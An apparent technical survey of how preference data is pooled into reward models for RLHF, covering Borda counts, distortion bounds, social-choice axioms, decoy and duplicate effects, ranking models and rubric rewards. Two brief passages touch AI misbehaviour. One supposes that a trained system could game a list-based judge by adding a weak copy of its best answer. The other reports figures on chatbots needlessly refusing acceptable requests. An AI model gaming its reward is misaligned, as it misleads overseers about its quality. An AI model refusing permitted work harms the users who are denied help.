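Suppose 51 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 49 per cent rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses accordingly. A beats each of the other answers with 51 per cent of the vote. But B wins 49 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 74.5 per cent, so the pooled reward puts B first. B can be defended as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the pooled reward would still put B first if the 51 per cent liked A far more than B and the others barely distinguished the answers, even though A would then have the higher average utility as well as majority support.

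When choices have no random part, each person's contribution to an answer's Borda count is the share of other answers they rank below it. The strength of a preference therefore affects the count only if it changes the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all users' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly benefits the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money.

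A pooled logit ranks the answers correctly if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across answers and all follow the same reasonably regular distribution. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because people disagree much more about one answer than about the others.

A dataset can also mix different instructions to annotators. In half of the HH-RLHF comparisons, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 3.7 per cent of the prompts. A model trained on both halves did so for 25.1 per cent.

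They then trained a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, which is wide when the two instructions favour different answers. Judging each answer by the lowest 1 per cent of its distribution reduced the figure to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 per cent for the standard model. The method doesn't need to know which instruction the annotator followed. However, it would also penalise the Pell Grant information, since people disagree about that as well.

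### When no method can recover the average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that for some populations, every method that uses only one comparison per person fails. In the paper's model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a scale β determines how consistently people choose the better option.

Suppose β = 5 and there are many options. 19.9 per cent of the population gives one special option a utility of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special option 0 and all others 0.1. Every option then wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other. No amount of data reveals which option is special, even though its average utility is 0.199 and the average for each of the others is 0.080.

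Repeated choices by the same person would reveal it. Someone who has chosen the special option once chooses it over a different alternative 62 per cent of the time, while choices among the other options show no such pattern. But using this information may mean overriding majorities. If the minority were slightly smaller, the special option would lose to every other option and still have the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that any rule that rarely picks an option beaten by all others faces the same limit, even with several comparisons per person.

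They measure the loss by distortion, the worst possible ratio between the highest achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. Without a limit on how far the system may move from its starting model, the guarantee for RLHF is worse than this, but its distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4. The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena's Bradley-Terry ranking.

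With such a limit, RLHF can do far worse. Suppose β is 10, and annotators almost always compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, rather than with each other. Nearly everyone gives A a utility of 0.1, B 0 and C 1, but one person in 5,000 gives B 1 and both A and C 0. A and B both lose almost every comparison with C, but B loses slightly less often because of its few supporters, so it gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never writes C, the limit keeps C rare and training favours B over A, although A's average utility is 500 times as high.

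An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by looking for a system whose answers win at least half of comparisons, on average, against those of any other system within the limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. These results describe worst cases, and a population in which one person in 5,000 determines the outcome is unusual. The danger is more realistic when a developer trains on comparisons between a different model's answers, which the system in training rarely writes.

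### Linear rewards that reverse a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a pooled linear reward can go wrong even where everyone agrees. The paper tests reward learning against two requirements from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow the majority on every pair whenever some reward function of the permitted form can do so. A linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula can violate both.

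A simplified version of their construction uses four answers with two attributes each. Seventy per cent of people weight the attributes 1 and 3, the other 30 per cent weight them −1 and 0, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer.

| Answer | Attributes | Utility to the 70% | Utility to the 30% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.6 |
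| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the fitted weights are about 0.4 and 0.2, which give C the higher reward. With only two weights to adjust, the fit depends almost entirely on the large differences between A, B and the rest, over which people disagree. Getting C and D right would barely improve it. (The published proof gives incorrect weights for the majority, but a simple correction repairs it.)

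Ranking two nearly identical answers wrongly does little harm in itself, but it matters more in training because the system can move further in the same wrong direction. For example, an answer with attributes 10 and −5 gets a reward of about 3, far above A's. But its utility is −5 to the majority and −10 to the minority, so both groups prefer all four original answers to it.

Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a wide range of loss functions besides the logit's. Their alternative first ranks answers by how many others each one beats by majority vote. It then builds a final ranking from the top down, filling each position with the highest-ranked remaining answer that some weighted sum of the recorded attributes could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This method satisfies both requirements if each person's own ranking follows a weighted sum of those attributes.

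A more flexible reward function doesn't necessarily prevent violations of Pareto optimality. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) construct violations for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. They also find that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions equally and the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. Majority consistency can still fail in that case.

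The formula for normally distributed differences suggests why the coverage matters. Under it, the pooled weights are an average of people's weights in which everyone counts positively, so they can't reverse a unanimous preference. The four answers in the table cover the possible directions very unevenly.

Hollender and Kraiczy apply these results to written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by treating each principle as a voter. Unanimity is much more likely among three principles than among thousands of annotators, so Pareto optimality matters more when the voters are principles.

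Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead add a separate correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the requirements. Such corrections always exist for answers in the data, but a new answer has none, so only the weighted sum can score it. They therefore also penalise mistakes that the weighted sum makes without the corrections. On a dataset of real preferences, the resulting linear reward had 16 per cent fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

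### Disagreement that better features cannot remove

Sometimes no reward function can match the pooled choices. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, a third as B, C, A, and a third as C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single reward function can't reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

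*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first arises when the model's features do not distinguish two answers, and the second when no reward can fit the pooled choices between answers that the features do distinguish. In this example, a model whose features are identical for A and C has only the first kind of loss, while a model that can distinguish all three answers has only the second. The total is the same for both models because the best either can do is predict 50 per cent for every pair.

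Adding features while keeping the old ones cannot raise a reward model's lowest achievable loss, because the model can ignore the new ones. Dong and colleagues nonetheless conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse, and on real datasets they often found the lowest loss at an intermediate number of features. The increase beyond that number presumably comes from limited data or from how they fitted the rewards. Their division of the loss is still useful for diagnosis. If the remaining loss comes from cycles, a larger network won't help, and the developer needs to know which annotators disagree.

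### Is average utility the right target?

Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility. He also assumed that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities.

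Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles. The utilities in a reward model describe how consistently people choose between answers, and Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that theirs concern outcomes without risk. Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't show that someone who rejects an answer 95 per cent of the time has more at stake than someone who accepts it 73 per cent of the time. In the example with the mild majority, if the two groups feel equally strongly and differ only in consistency, the average utility of the option is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on a common scale, and the pooled logit was right to favour it.

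Even if the utilities do measure strength of preference, maximising the average would let a small group of fanatics override everyone else, through the same arithmetic that protects low-income students. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Ge and colleagues argue that when people disagree because their values differ, a method should be judged by the principles it satisfies, such as following unanimous preferences. This avoids comparing how strongly different people feel, but no method can satisfy every attractive principle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites the best-known such result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always produce a consistent ranking, follow unanimous preferences and rank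 each pair only by how people rank that pair, unless one person dictates the result.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that reward learning combines two problems: predicting preferences about new answers and deciding what to do when people disagree. Researchers have concentrated almost entirely on prediction. As with the kidney patients, a model that predicts choices accurately can still be a bad basis for a decision.

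Dai and Fleisig also note that annotators may not represent the people a system affects, and that annotators' choices may not accurately reflect what matters to them. For example, an annotator may prefer longer answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but care much more that the system learns to avoid stereotypes.

A chatbot, unlike an election, doesn't always have to produce the same result for everyone. It could mention Pell Grants to the students who are likely to need them, and a developer who records who made each comparison could estimate different weights for different users. That would remove much of the conflict over tone, length and topic. It wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should answer a dangerous request, because the answer also affects people other than the user. For such questions, the developer has to decide how much weight to give a minority with strong preferences,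 which can't be determined by estimation alone.

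## Options that change each other's appeal: decoys, duplicates and ranked answers

The problems described so far can all arise when people choose between two options, but adding a third creates a new problem. The logit implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Real choices violate IIA in two ways. First, an option that closely resembles another takes most of its share from that one. Economists can model this by changing their assumptions about the random part of utility. Second, a new option can change how attractive the existing ones seem, and no assumption about the random part can account for that.

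### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose commuters are equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the shares should become 50 per cent for driving and 25 per cent for each bus. But the logit keeps the odds between driving and the red bus at one to one and gives identical buses equal shares, so it predicts a third for each option, a drop of 17 percentage points for driving. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960.

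The logit goes wrong because it draws a separate random part for each option. Someone who dislikes buses for a reason the analyst did not record will dislike both, so the random parts for the two buses should move together. (Pooling people with different tastes violates IIA for the same reason.)

A nested logit allows for this. The analyst sorts similar options into groups, called nests, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how independent the random parts within a nest are. The two buses together then have the utility

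λ × log(exp(V(red)/λ) + exp(V(blue)/λ))

and an ordinary logit describes the choice between driving and this nest. If all three options have V = 0, the share who drive is 1/(1 + 2^λ). That is 33 per cent at λ = 1, which is the ordinary logit, 41 per cent at λ = 0.5, and close to 50 per cent as λ approaches zero. The correlation between the random parts of the two buses is 1 − λ². The analyst has to choose the nests, and IIA still holds inside each one. A probit with correlated normal errors needs no nests but has a separate correlation for every pair of options.

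Correlated errors matter for pairs too. In an ordinary logit, an answer with a utility advantage of 0.3 wins 57.4 per cent of comparisons. If the two answers are versions of the same text and the random parts of their utilities have a correlation of 0.9, the nested logit predicts 72 per cent, because most of the noise is common to both and cancels out. A developer who fits an ordinary logit to that share would estimate the advantage at 0.95, about three times its true size. So when researchers study length bias by having annotators compare an answer with a padded version of itself, the fitted weight on length may be too large relative to weights from comparisons of unrelated answers.

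### When a third option raises another's share

In a random utility model, adding an option cannot raise the share of an existing one, no matter how the random parts of utility are correlated. Anyone who picks A from A, B and C gets the most utility from A, and so would also pick it from A and B. Economists call this property regularity.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed that people violate it. They used pairs of products described by two attributes, such as the price and quality of a beer, with each product better than the other on one attribute. They then added a decoy that was worse than one product on both attributes but worse than the other on only one. The decoy made people more likely to choose the product that beat it on both attributes, which is known as the attraction effect.

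Itamar Simonson described the related compromise effect in 1989, in which people choose an option more often when a new one makes it the middle choice. Two experiments from 1992 show how large these effects can be. In each, one group chose between two options and another group chose among three.

| Option | Share with two options | Share with three options |
|---|---|---|
| $6 in cash | 64% | 52% |
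| Elegant pen | 36% | 46% |
| Less attractive pen | – | 2% |
| Camera at $170 | 50% | 22% |
| Camera at $240 | 50% | 57% |
| Camera at $470 | – | 21% |

Adding a less attractive pen raised the elegant pen's share by ten percentage points, even though hardly anyone chose the added pen. When an expensive camera was added, only the cheapest camera lost share, and the middle one gained. Simonson also found that both effects tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choices to others. Annotators who have to write a reason for each label are in a similar position.

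The general remedy is McFadden's universal logit, in which an option's utility may depend on the whole set of options. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits this utility into a base value, an effect for each other option present, an effect for each pair of other options, and so on. In the pen experiment, adding the decoy raises the log odds of choosing the elegant pen over cash from −0.58 to −0.12, so the decoy adds about 0.45 to the pen's relative utility. A compromise effect depends on two other options at once, because an option is in the middle only if there is another on each side. The universal logit can reproduce any pattern of choices, so it predicts nothing until the analyst restricts it. *DeepHalo* restricts it with a neural network whose number of layers limits how many other options can act together.

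The attraction and compromise effects probably don't have a single cause. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) analyses a rule in which people score options by their rank on each attribute and pay varying attention to the attributes. If two attributes get equal attention, and first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points, the option that dominates the decoy comes first on one attribute and second on the other, for 5 points. Its competitor earns only 4, because it comes first on one attribute but the decoy pushes it down to third on the other. The rule therefore produces the attraction effect. But a compromise option comes second on both attributes and earns 4 points, the same as each extreme, so it can never beat both of them.

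### Does the attraction effect need a table of numbers?

In 2014 two groups of researchers questioned whether the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. Across 38 studies, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when numbers described every attribute, but usually not when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn tried to produce the effect 91 times and obtained it reliably in only 11. They generally did not find it when they used verbal descriptions or pictures.

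Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that one option dominates the decoy and don't already have a strong preference between the other two options. People can easily miss the dominance when the options are shown as photographs. The three researchers also stressed that the original experiment tested regularity, a basic assumption of choice theory, and that shops have little reason to stock products that are plainly worse than others they sell.

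The critics and the original researchers largely agree about when the effect appears, but disagree about how much the effect matters if those conditions are rare. It has occurred outside the laboratory, and *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) cites field data as well as experiments.

Chatbot answers are more like hotel photographs than tables. An annotator reading three long answers may not notice that one is worse than another in every respect, so the 2014 results give some reason to expect weak decoy effects in ordinary annotation. This is much easier to notice if the annotator also sees numerical scores on several criteria, or if one answer is an obviously damaged copy of another.

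### Similar paths around an obstacle

Robots that learn from human movements face the duplicates problem because every movement has countless others very close to it. They usually model human choices with the same logit over movements that the coffee-carrying robot used. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this model by asking people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group had the same two paths plus two more on the right, similar to the original right-hand path and equally long. The logit predicts that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, but it was 41 per cent.

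Their alternative divides exp(reward) for each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are. Three similar paths on the right then count roughly as one, and the predicted share going left stays at 47.5 per cent. The observed share was 41 per cent, which is not significantly different from the prediction, but the group had only 37 people, so the result is compatible with true shares from about 25 to 57 per cent.

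The same mistake distorts what a robot learns from a demonstration. If a person's movement has many close alternatives, the logit gives it a low probability even under the correct reward. The robot therefore learns too little from such movements and too much from movements with few close alternatives.

The evidence from a real robot arm is mixed. Twelve people demonstrated three tasks, and the researchers checked whether the result stayed the same when they changed the random sample of alternative movements used in learning. When the robot learned to avoid a laptop from a single demonstration, the new model was more consistent than the ordinary logit with up to 100 alternatives, and the two were equally consistent with 300 or more. When the robot learned from all twelve demonstrations combined, the ordinary logit was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the researchers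 could not tell which model was more accurate.

### Four answers to one question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that duplicates can also make RLHF reward the wrong answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 per cent prefer another, and nobody minds which answer of their preferred kind they get. Shown two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose them 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. A logit fitted to these choices gives the unpopular kind a higher reward than the popular kind, by log(4/3), or 0.29, even though the unpopular kind would lose a direct comparison by 60 to 40.

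A better starting model makes this worse, because it writes more answers of the popular kind, which then compete with one another. When the starting model writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time and annotators choose the best of four answers, the formula Xu and colleagues derive implies that the popular kind gets the higher reward only if more than 66 per cent of people prefer it. If the model writes the popular kind 95 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 73 per cent.

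They demonstrated the problem with a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70 per cent of the time and a concise one 30 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers matched these choices on about 70 per cent of test pairs. One trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers matched them on fewer than half, and tended to favour GPT-3.5. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a real reward model, but not how often human annotators are so clearly divided, because the researchers wrote that division into the instructions.

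Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem by using pairs, but some other training methods fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning trains a language model so that the ratio of its probabilities of writing two answers matches the ratio of people's choices between them. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea that has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40 per cent prefer one that has 100. Each wording of the popular idea should then be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so the trained model expresses the popular idea only 13 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since a long answer has more equivalent wordings. In RLHF with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, extra wordings only divide up the probability that the starting model gives an idea, so they do not affect how often the trained model expresses it.

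A third answer can still affect rewards fitted to pairs. When people's tastes differ, the pooled reward follows the Borda count, which can change when the comparisons include another answer. In a simulation from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF almost always produced the majority's favourite of two answers, but switched to the other once the data included a third. A maximal lottery, the kind of solution that Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find, kept the majority's favourite.

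### Training on rankings

Developers often collect judgements of more than two answers at once and then split them into pairwise comparisons. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) notes that OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked several answers to each prompt, and the researchers converted each ranking into all the pairs it contained.

Whether splitting the data into pairs solves the duplicates problem depends on what the annotators report. Suppose there are one concise answer and three informative ones, and 30 per cent of annotators prefer concise answers. If annotators name only the best answer, the developer can record a win for it over each of the other three. A vote for the concise answer then counts as three wins over informative answers, but a vote for an informative answer counts as only one loss for the concise one. The concise answer therefore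 wins 0.9 out of every 1.6 pairings with an informative answer, or 56 per cent, the same wrong share that a logit fitted to the four-way choices gives. If annotators rank all four answers, the data include every pairing of the concise answer with an informative one, and the concise answer wins the correct 30 per cent.

Tang and Feng argue that splitting rankings discards information, and they extend DPO to train on the rankings directly. They try two models of how people rank:

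- In the ranked version of the logit, a person picks the best answer, then the best of those remaining, and so on.
- In the Mallows model, there is one central ranking, and other rankings become less likely by a constant factor with each step away from it.

Both versions did better than the comparison methods with the language models Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Tang and Feng later added Mistral and got similar results.

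These gains show that rankings are useful, but neither model handles duplicates well. When fitted to complete rankings in the example above, the ranked logit predicts that the concise answer wins 20 per cent of direct comparisons instead of the correct 30. If annotators name only the best answer, the Mallows model puts the concise one first, because it assumes that the answer chosen most often also ranks highest. The nested logit, which Tang and Feng mention as another random utility model, would be a natural candidate for answers that come in similar groups.

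### What choices among three reveal

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that pairwise comparisons are not enough to learn how errors are correlated. In their model, the utilities of all options follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose driving, the red bus and the blue bus all have an average utility of 0 and a variance of 1. Each option then wins half its comparisons with each of the others, whatever the correlation between the buses. But when people choose among all three, they drive 33 per cent of the time if the utilities are independent, and 45 per cent if the two buses' utilities have a correlation of 0.9.

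Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that choices among three options always suffice to recover the averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary level and scale. The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Their negative result applies when only the overall share of wins in each pair is known. Linking several comparisons to the same person can also reveal correlations, as in a mixed logit.

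They tested the method on people's ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films. Given a person's ranking of four items, the model had to predict which of two others that person preferred. On the sushi dataset in which everyone ranked every item, it was 68 per cent accurate, compared with 66 per cent for an ordinary logit. Accuracy barely improved on films and jokes. In simulated data with strong correlations and no differences in average utility, accuracy rose from 50 to 79 per cent. The gains on real data were small because most people agreed about which items were better, so averages alone already gave much of the achievable accuracy.

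Correlations became important when the models recommended a sushi menu with more than one item. For one item, every model recommended fatty tuna. For two, the logit recommended fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to the same people. The model trained on choices among three items recommended ordinary tuna and sea urchin; some people love sea urchin and others hate it. A chatbot that gives everyone one answer is like the one-item menu, so its developer can largely ignore the correlations. They matter if the chatbot offers several drafts, or uses what someone liked before to predict what they will like next.

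### How context can enter a comparison of two

Even when an annotator compares only two answers, with no third to act as a decoy, each answer can affect how the other is judged. A moderately careful answer may seem excellent beside a sloppy one but careless beside a meticulous one. In the universal logit, the log odds for a pair combine the difference in base utility with the effect of each answer on the other, and that pair's win rate is not enough to separate the two.

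Annotators also judge many pairs in a row, and what they have just read may change what they expect. Consumer experiments from the early 1990s found that the trade-offs people saw in one choice affected their next choice. A developer can test for this by randomising the order of the pairs and checking whether a pair's labels vary with the pair shown before it.

Decoys can affect preference data most directly when annotators rank several answers. The answers to a prompt usually all come from one language model, so a common style will appear several times in the list. If annotators name only the best answer, the answers in that style split the votes, which counts against the style. The attraction effect would favour the style, because its best answer appears alongside inferior versions of itself. A reward model that assigns each answer one number would include both effects in that number, with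 no way to separate them from quality.

### Decoys for language models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, sometimes with a whole list of answers in one prompt, so it matters whether the models respond to decoys. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters for six occupations. In one example, a hospital needs a nurse with experience in clinical decision-making and patient care, and the prompt says that the two matter equally. One candidate has 3 years of experience in decision-making and 6 in patient care, and another has 6 and 3. The decoy has 2 and 5, which is worse than the first candidate on both counts but better than the second on patient care.

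The researchers presented the candidates in every order, because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. In all six occupations with GPT-3.5, and in five with GPT-4, the decoy raised the probability of choosing the candidate who dominated it. The exception was the mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as that candidate. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit the decoy effect by submitting a second, weaker CV. Similarly, if the training reward came from a judge that compared answers in a list, a system that could place several answers on the list might learn to include a poor version of its best one.

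These models are several generations old. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested twelve newer ones, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium product. A sentence before the question described the purchase as either a treat or a practical necessity, and there was no decoy. Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat, and on average its share more than doubled. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were consistently less sensitive to the description.

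The researchers compared these results with a theory of human choice in which context changes the weights, so that people who think of a purchase as a treat care more about quality and less about price. The models' choices moved in the predicted direction, but both weights changed as predicted in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue. A language model can therefore reproduce a human pattern of choices while trading off the attributes differently, which would matter to anyone fitting attribute weights to its labels.

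Sun and colleagues also found that earlier items affect a model's choices. They put eight unanswered shopping problems about other products before a neutral question. When all eight described treats, seven open models chose the premium product 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 49 per cent when all eight described practical purchases. A developer can avoid this effect by giving a model judge each pair in a fresh prompt, but can't clear a human annotator's memory between pairs.

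Experiments on language models cannot replace tests on people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave language models real individuals' answers to more than 500 questions and asked the models to predict those individuals' answers in 19 new studies. The correlation across people between predicted and actual answers averaged only 0.20. Among other distortions, the researchers found that the simulated people were too rational, which would be a serious problem in a study of decoys.

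Language models did not necessarily learn the attraction effect from human preference labels. In 2023 Itay Itzhak and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in instruction-tuned models, but some of those models had learned from example answers rather than comparisons.

None of the experiments described here measured decoy effects in the human labels that train reward models. The people in them chose products, paths and sushi, while language models made the choices in the experiments on chatbot answers and hiring. A developer could test for decoy effects directly and fairly cheaply by showing some annotators two answers and others the same two plus a visibly worse version of one. If the better version's share of the votes rises when the worse one is present, annotators violate regularity, and no reward model that scores each answer separately can fit both sets of labels.

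## Rubric rewards: attributes and weights written by hand

Developers can write down a reward's attributes and weights instead of estimating the weights from comparisons. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, each worth a number of points. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the points become the reward. Developers use rubrics mostly for open-ended questions, in medicine or science for example, where a program can't simply check the final answer.

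A rubric reward is a weighted sum of readable attributes, so it resembles McFadden's model of commuters more closely than a neural reward model does. But people write the weights by hand instead of estimating them, which changes some of the econometric problems.

### From a checklist to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. During training, the system writes 16 answers to a question and the judge scores each one. Answers that score above average then become more likely.

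One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. Suppose the system writes a short answer that recommends 150 mEq and explains why, and a long one that works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq without a warning.

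| Criterion | Points | Short, safe answer | Long, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | yes | no |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 | no | first half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | no | yes |
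| Mentions that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | no | yes |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risks | −1 | no | yes |

The reward is usually the points earned divided by the positive points available, here 22. The short answer earns 9 points, for a reward of 0.41. The long answer also earns 9 points, although it recommends more than five times the safe dose. If the judge gives it credit for the half-met criterion, it earns 12 points and its reward rises to 0.55, above the short answer's.

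In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with four fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, the safe answer gets 0.49, while the unsafe one gets 0.38 from a strict judge and 0.51 from a lenient one.

### Fitted, assigned or left to the judge

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early OpenAI system that fitted its weights. The goal was for a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely without refusing harmless ones. A judge scored about 20 features of each answer. Most features were the probability that a simple statement about the answer was true, such as that it criticises the user. The reward was a weighted sum of these features plus the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

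To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each request and ranked them by a written policy. For a harmful request, a brief, polite refusal came first, a judgemental one lower, and an answer with forbidden content last. The fit minimised the average over all pairs of

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. No annotator chose between these answers, so the weights do not measure anyone's tastes. They are numbers that make the reward follow the policy.

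Mu and colleagues compared the fitted weights with evenly spaced hand-set weights, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content, and with the same hand-set weights multiplied by ten. On a score that combines safety with avoiding needless refusals, the fitted weights reached 94.1 per cent and the two hand-set versions 93.1 and 92.9. With standard errors of almost one point, these differences could easily be chance. But the trained system refused in the ideal style 76.7 per cent of the time with the fitted weights, 67.5 per cent with the large hand-set weights and 2.9 per cent with the small ones. The two hand-set versions differ only in scale, so the small weights were evidently too weak relative to the helpfulness score.

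The rule-based reward also did better than human feedback in a human evaluation of larger models, with a combined score of 97.1 per cent against 91.7. The system trained on annotators' ratings gave no unsafe answers, but it refused 15 per cent of acceptable requests, compared with 3 per cent for the system trained on the rule-based reward. An earlier version had refused every acceptable request. Only a third of the acceptable requests in its data had a refusal among the low-rated answers, so the ratings contained too little evidence that needless refusals were bad.

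Experts can also assign the weights directly. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and every conversation counts equally in the final score. Five points therefore affect the final score more in a conversation where the positive criteria total 20 points than in one where they total 60.

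A third option is to leave the weighting to the judge, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. The judge sees the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled by importance, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This method produced the best results overall in their experiments. They describe the fixed weighted sum as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

Whether training used a rubric mattered more than who wrote the rubric. The table shows how a small Qwen model scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations after different kinds of training.

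| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating with physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Judge's rating with model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score only slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. Moderate changes in relative weights had little effect in both papers, though none of these experiments compared all three sources of weights on one task.

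Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the six positive criteria in the bicarbonate rubric are independent and answers meet each one equally often. The weighted total then correlates at 0.96 with a plain count of criteria met. If the criteria instead correlate with one another at 0.3, the figure rises to 0.99. Weights matter mainly when criteria conflict, as they do for the two answers about bicarbonate.

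### Combining criteria in 2026

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the weighted sum of separate yes-or-no verdicts remains the standard choice, and warns that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. The sum is therefore a compensatory rule, like the weighted sums fitted to kidney choices. In their instructions for writing medical rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues call an answer invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but their weighted sum does not enforce this.

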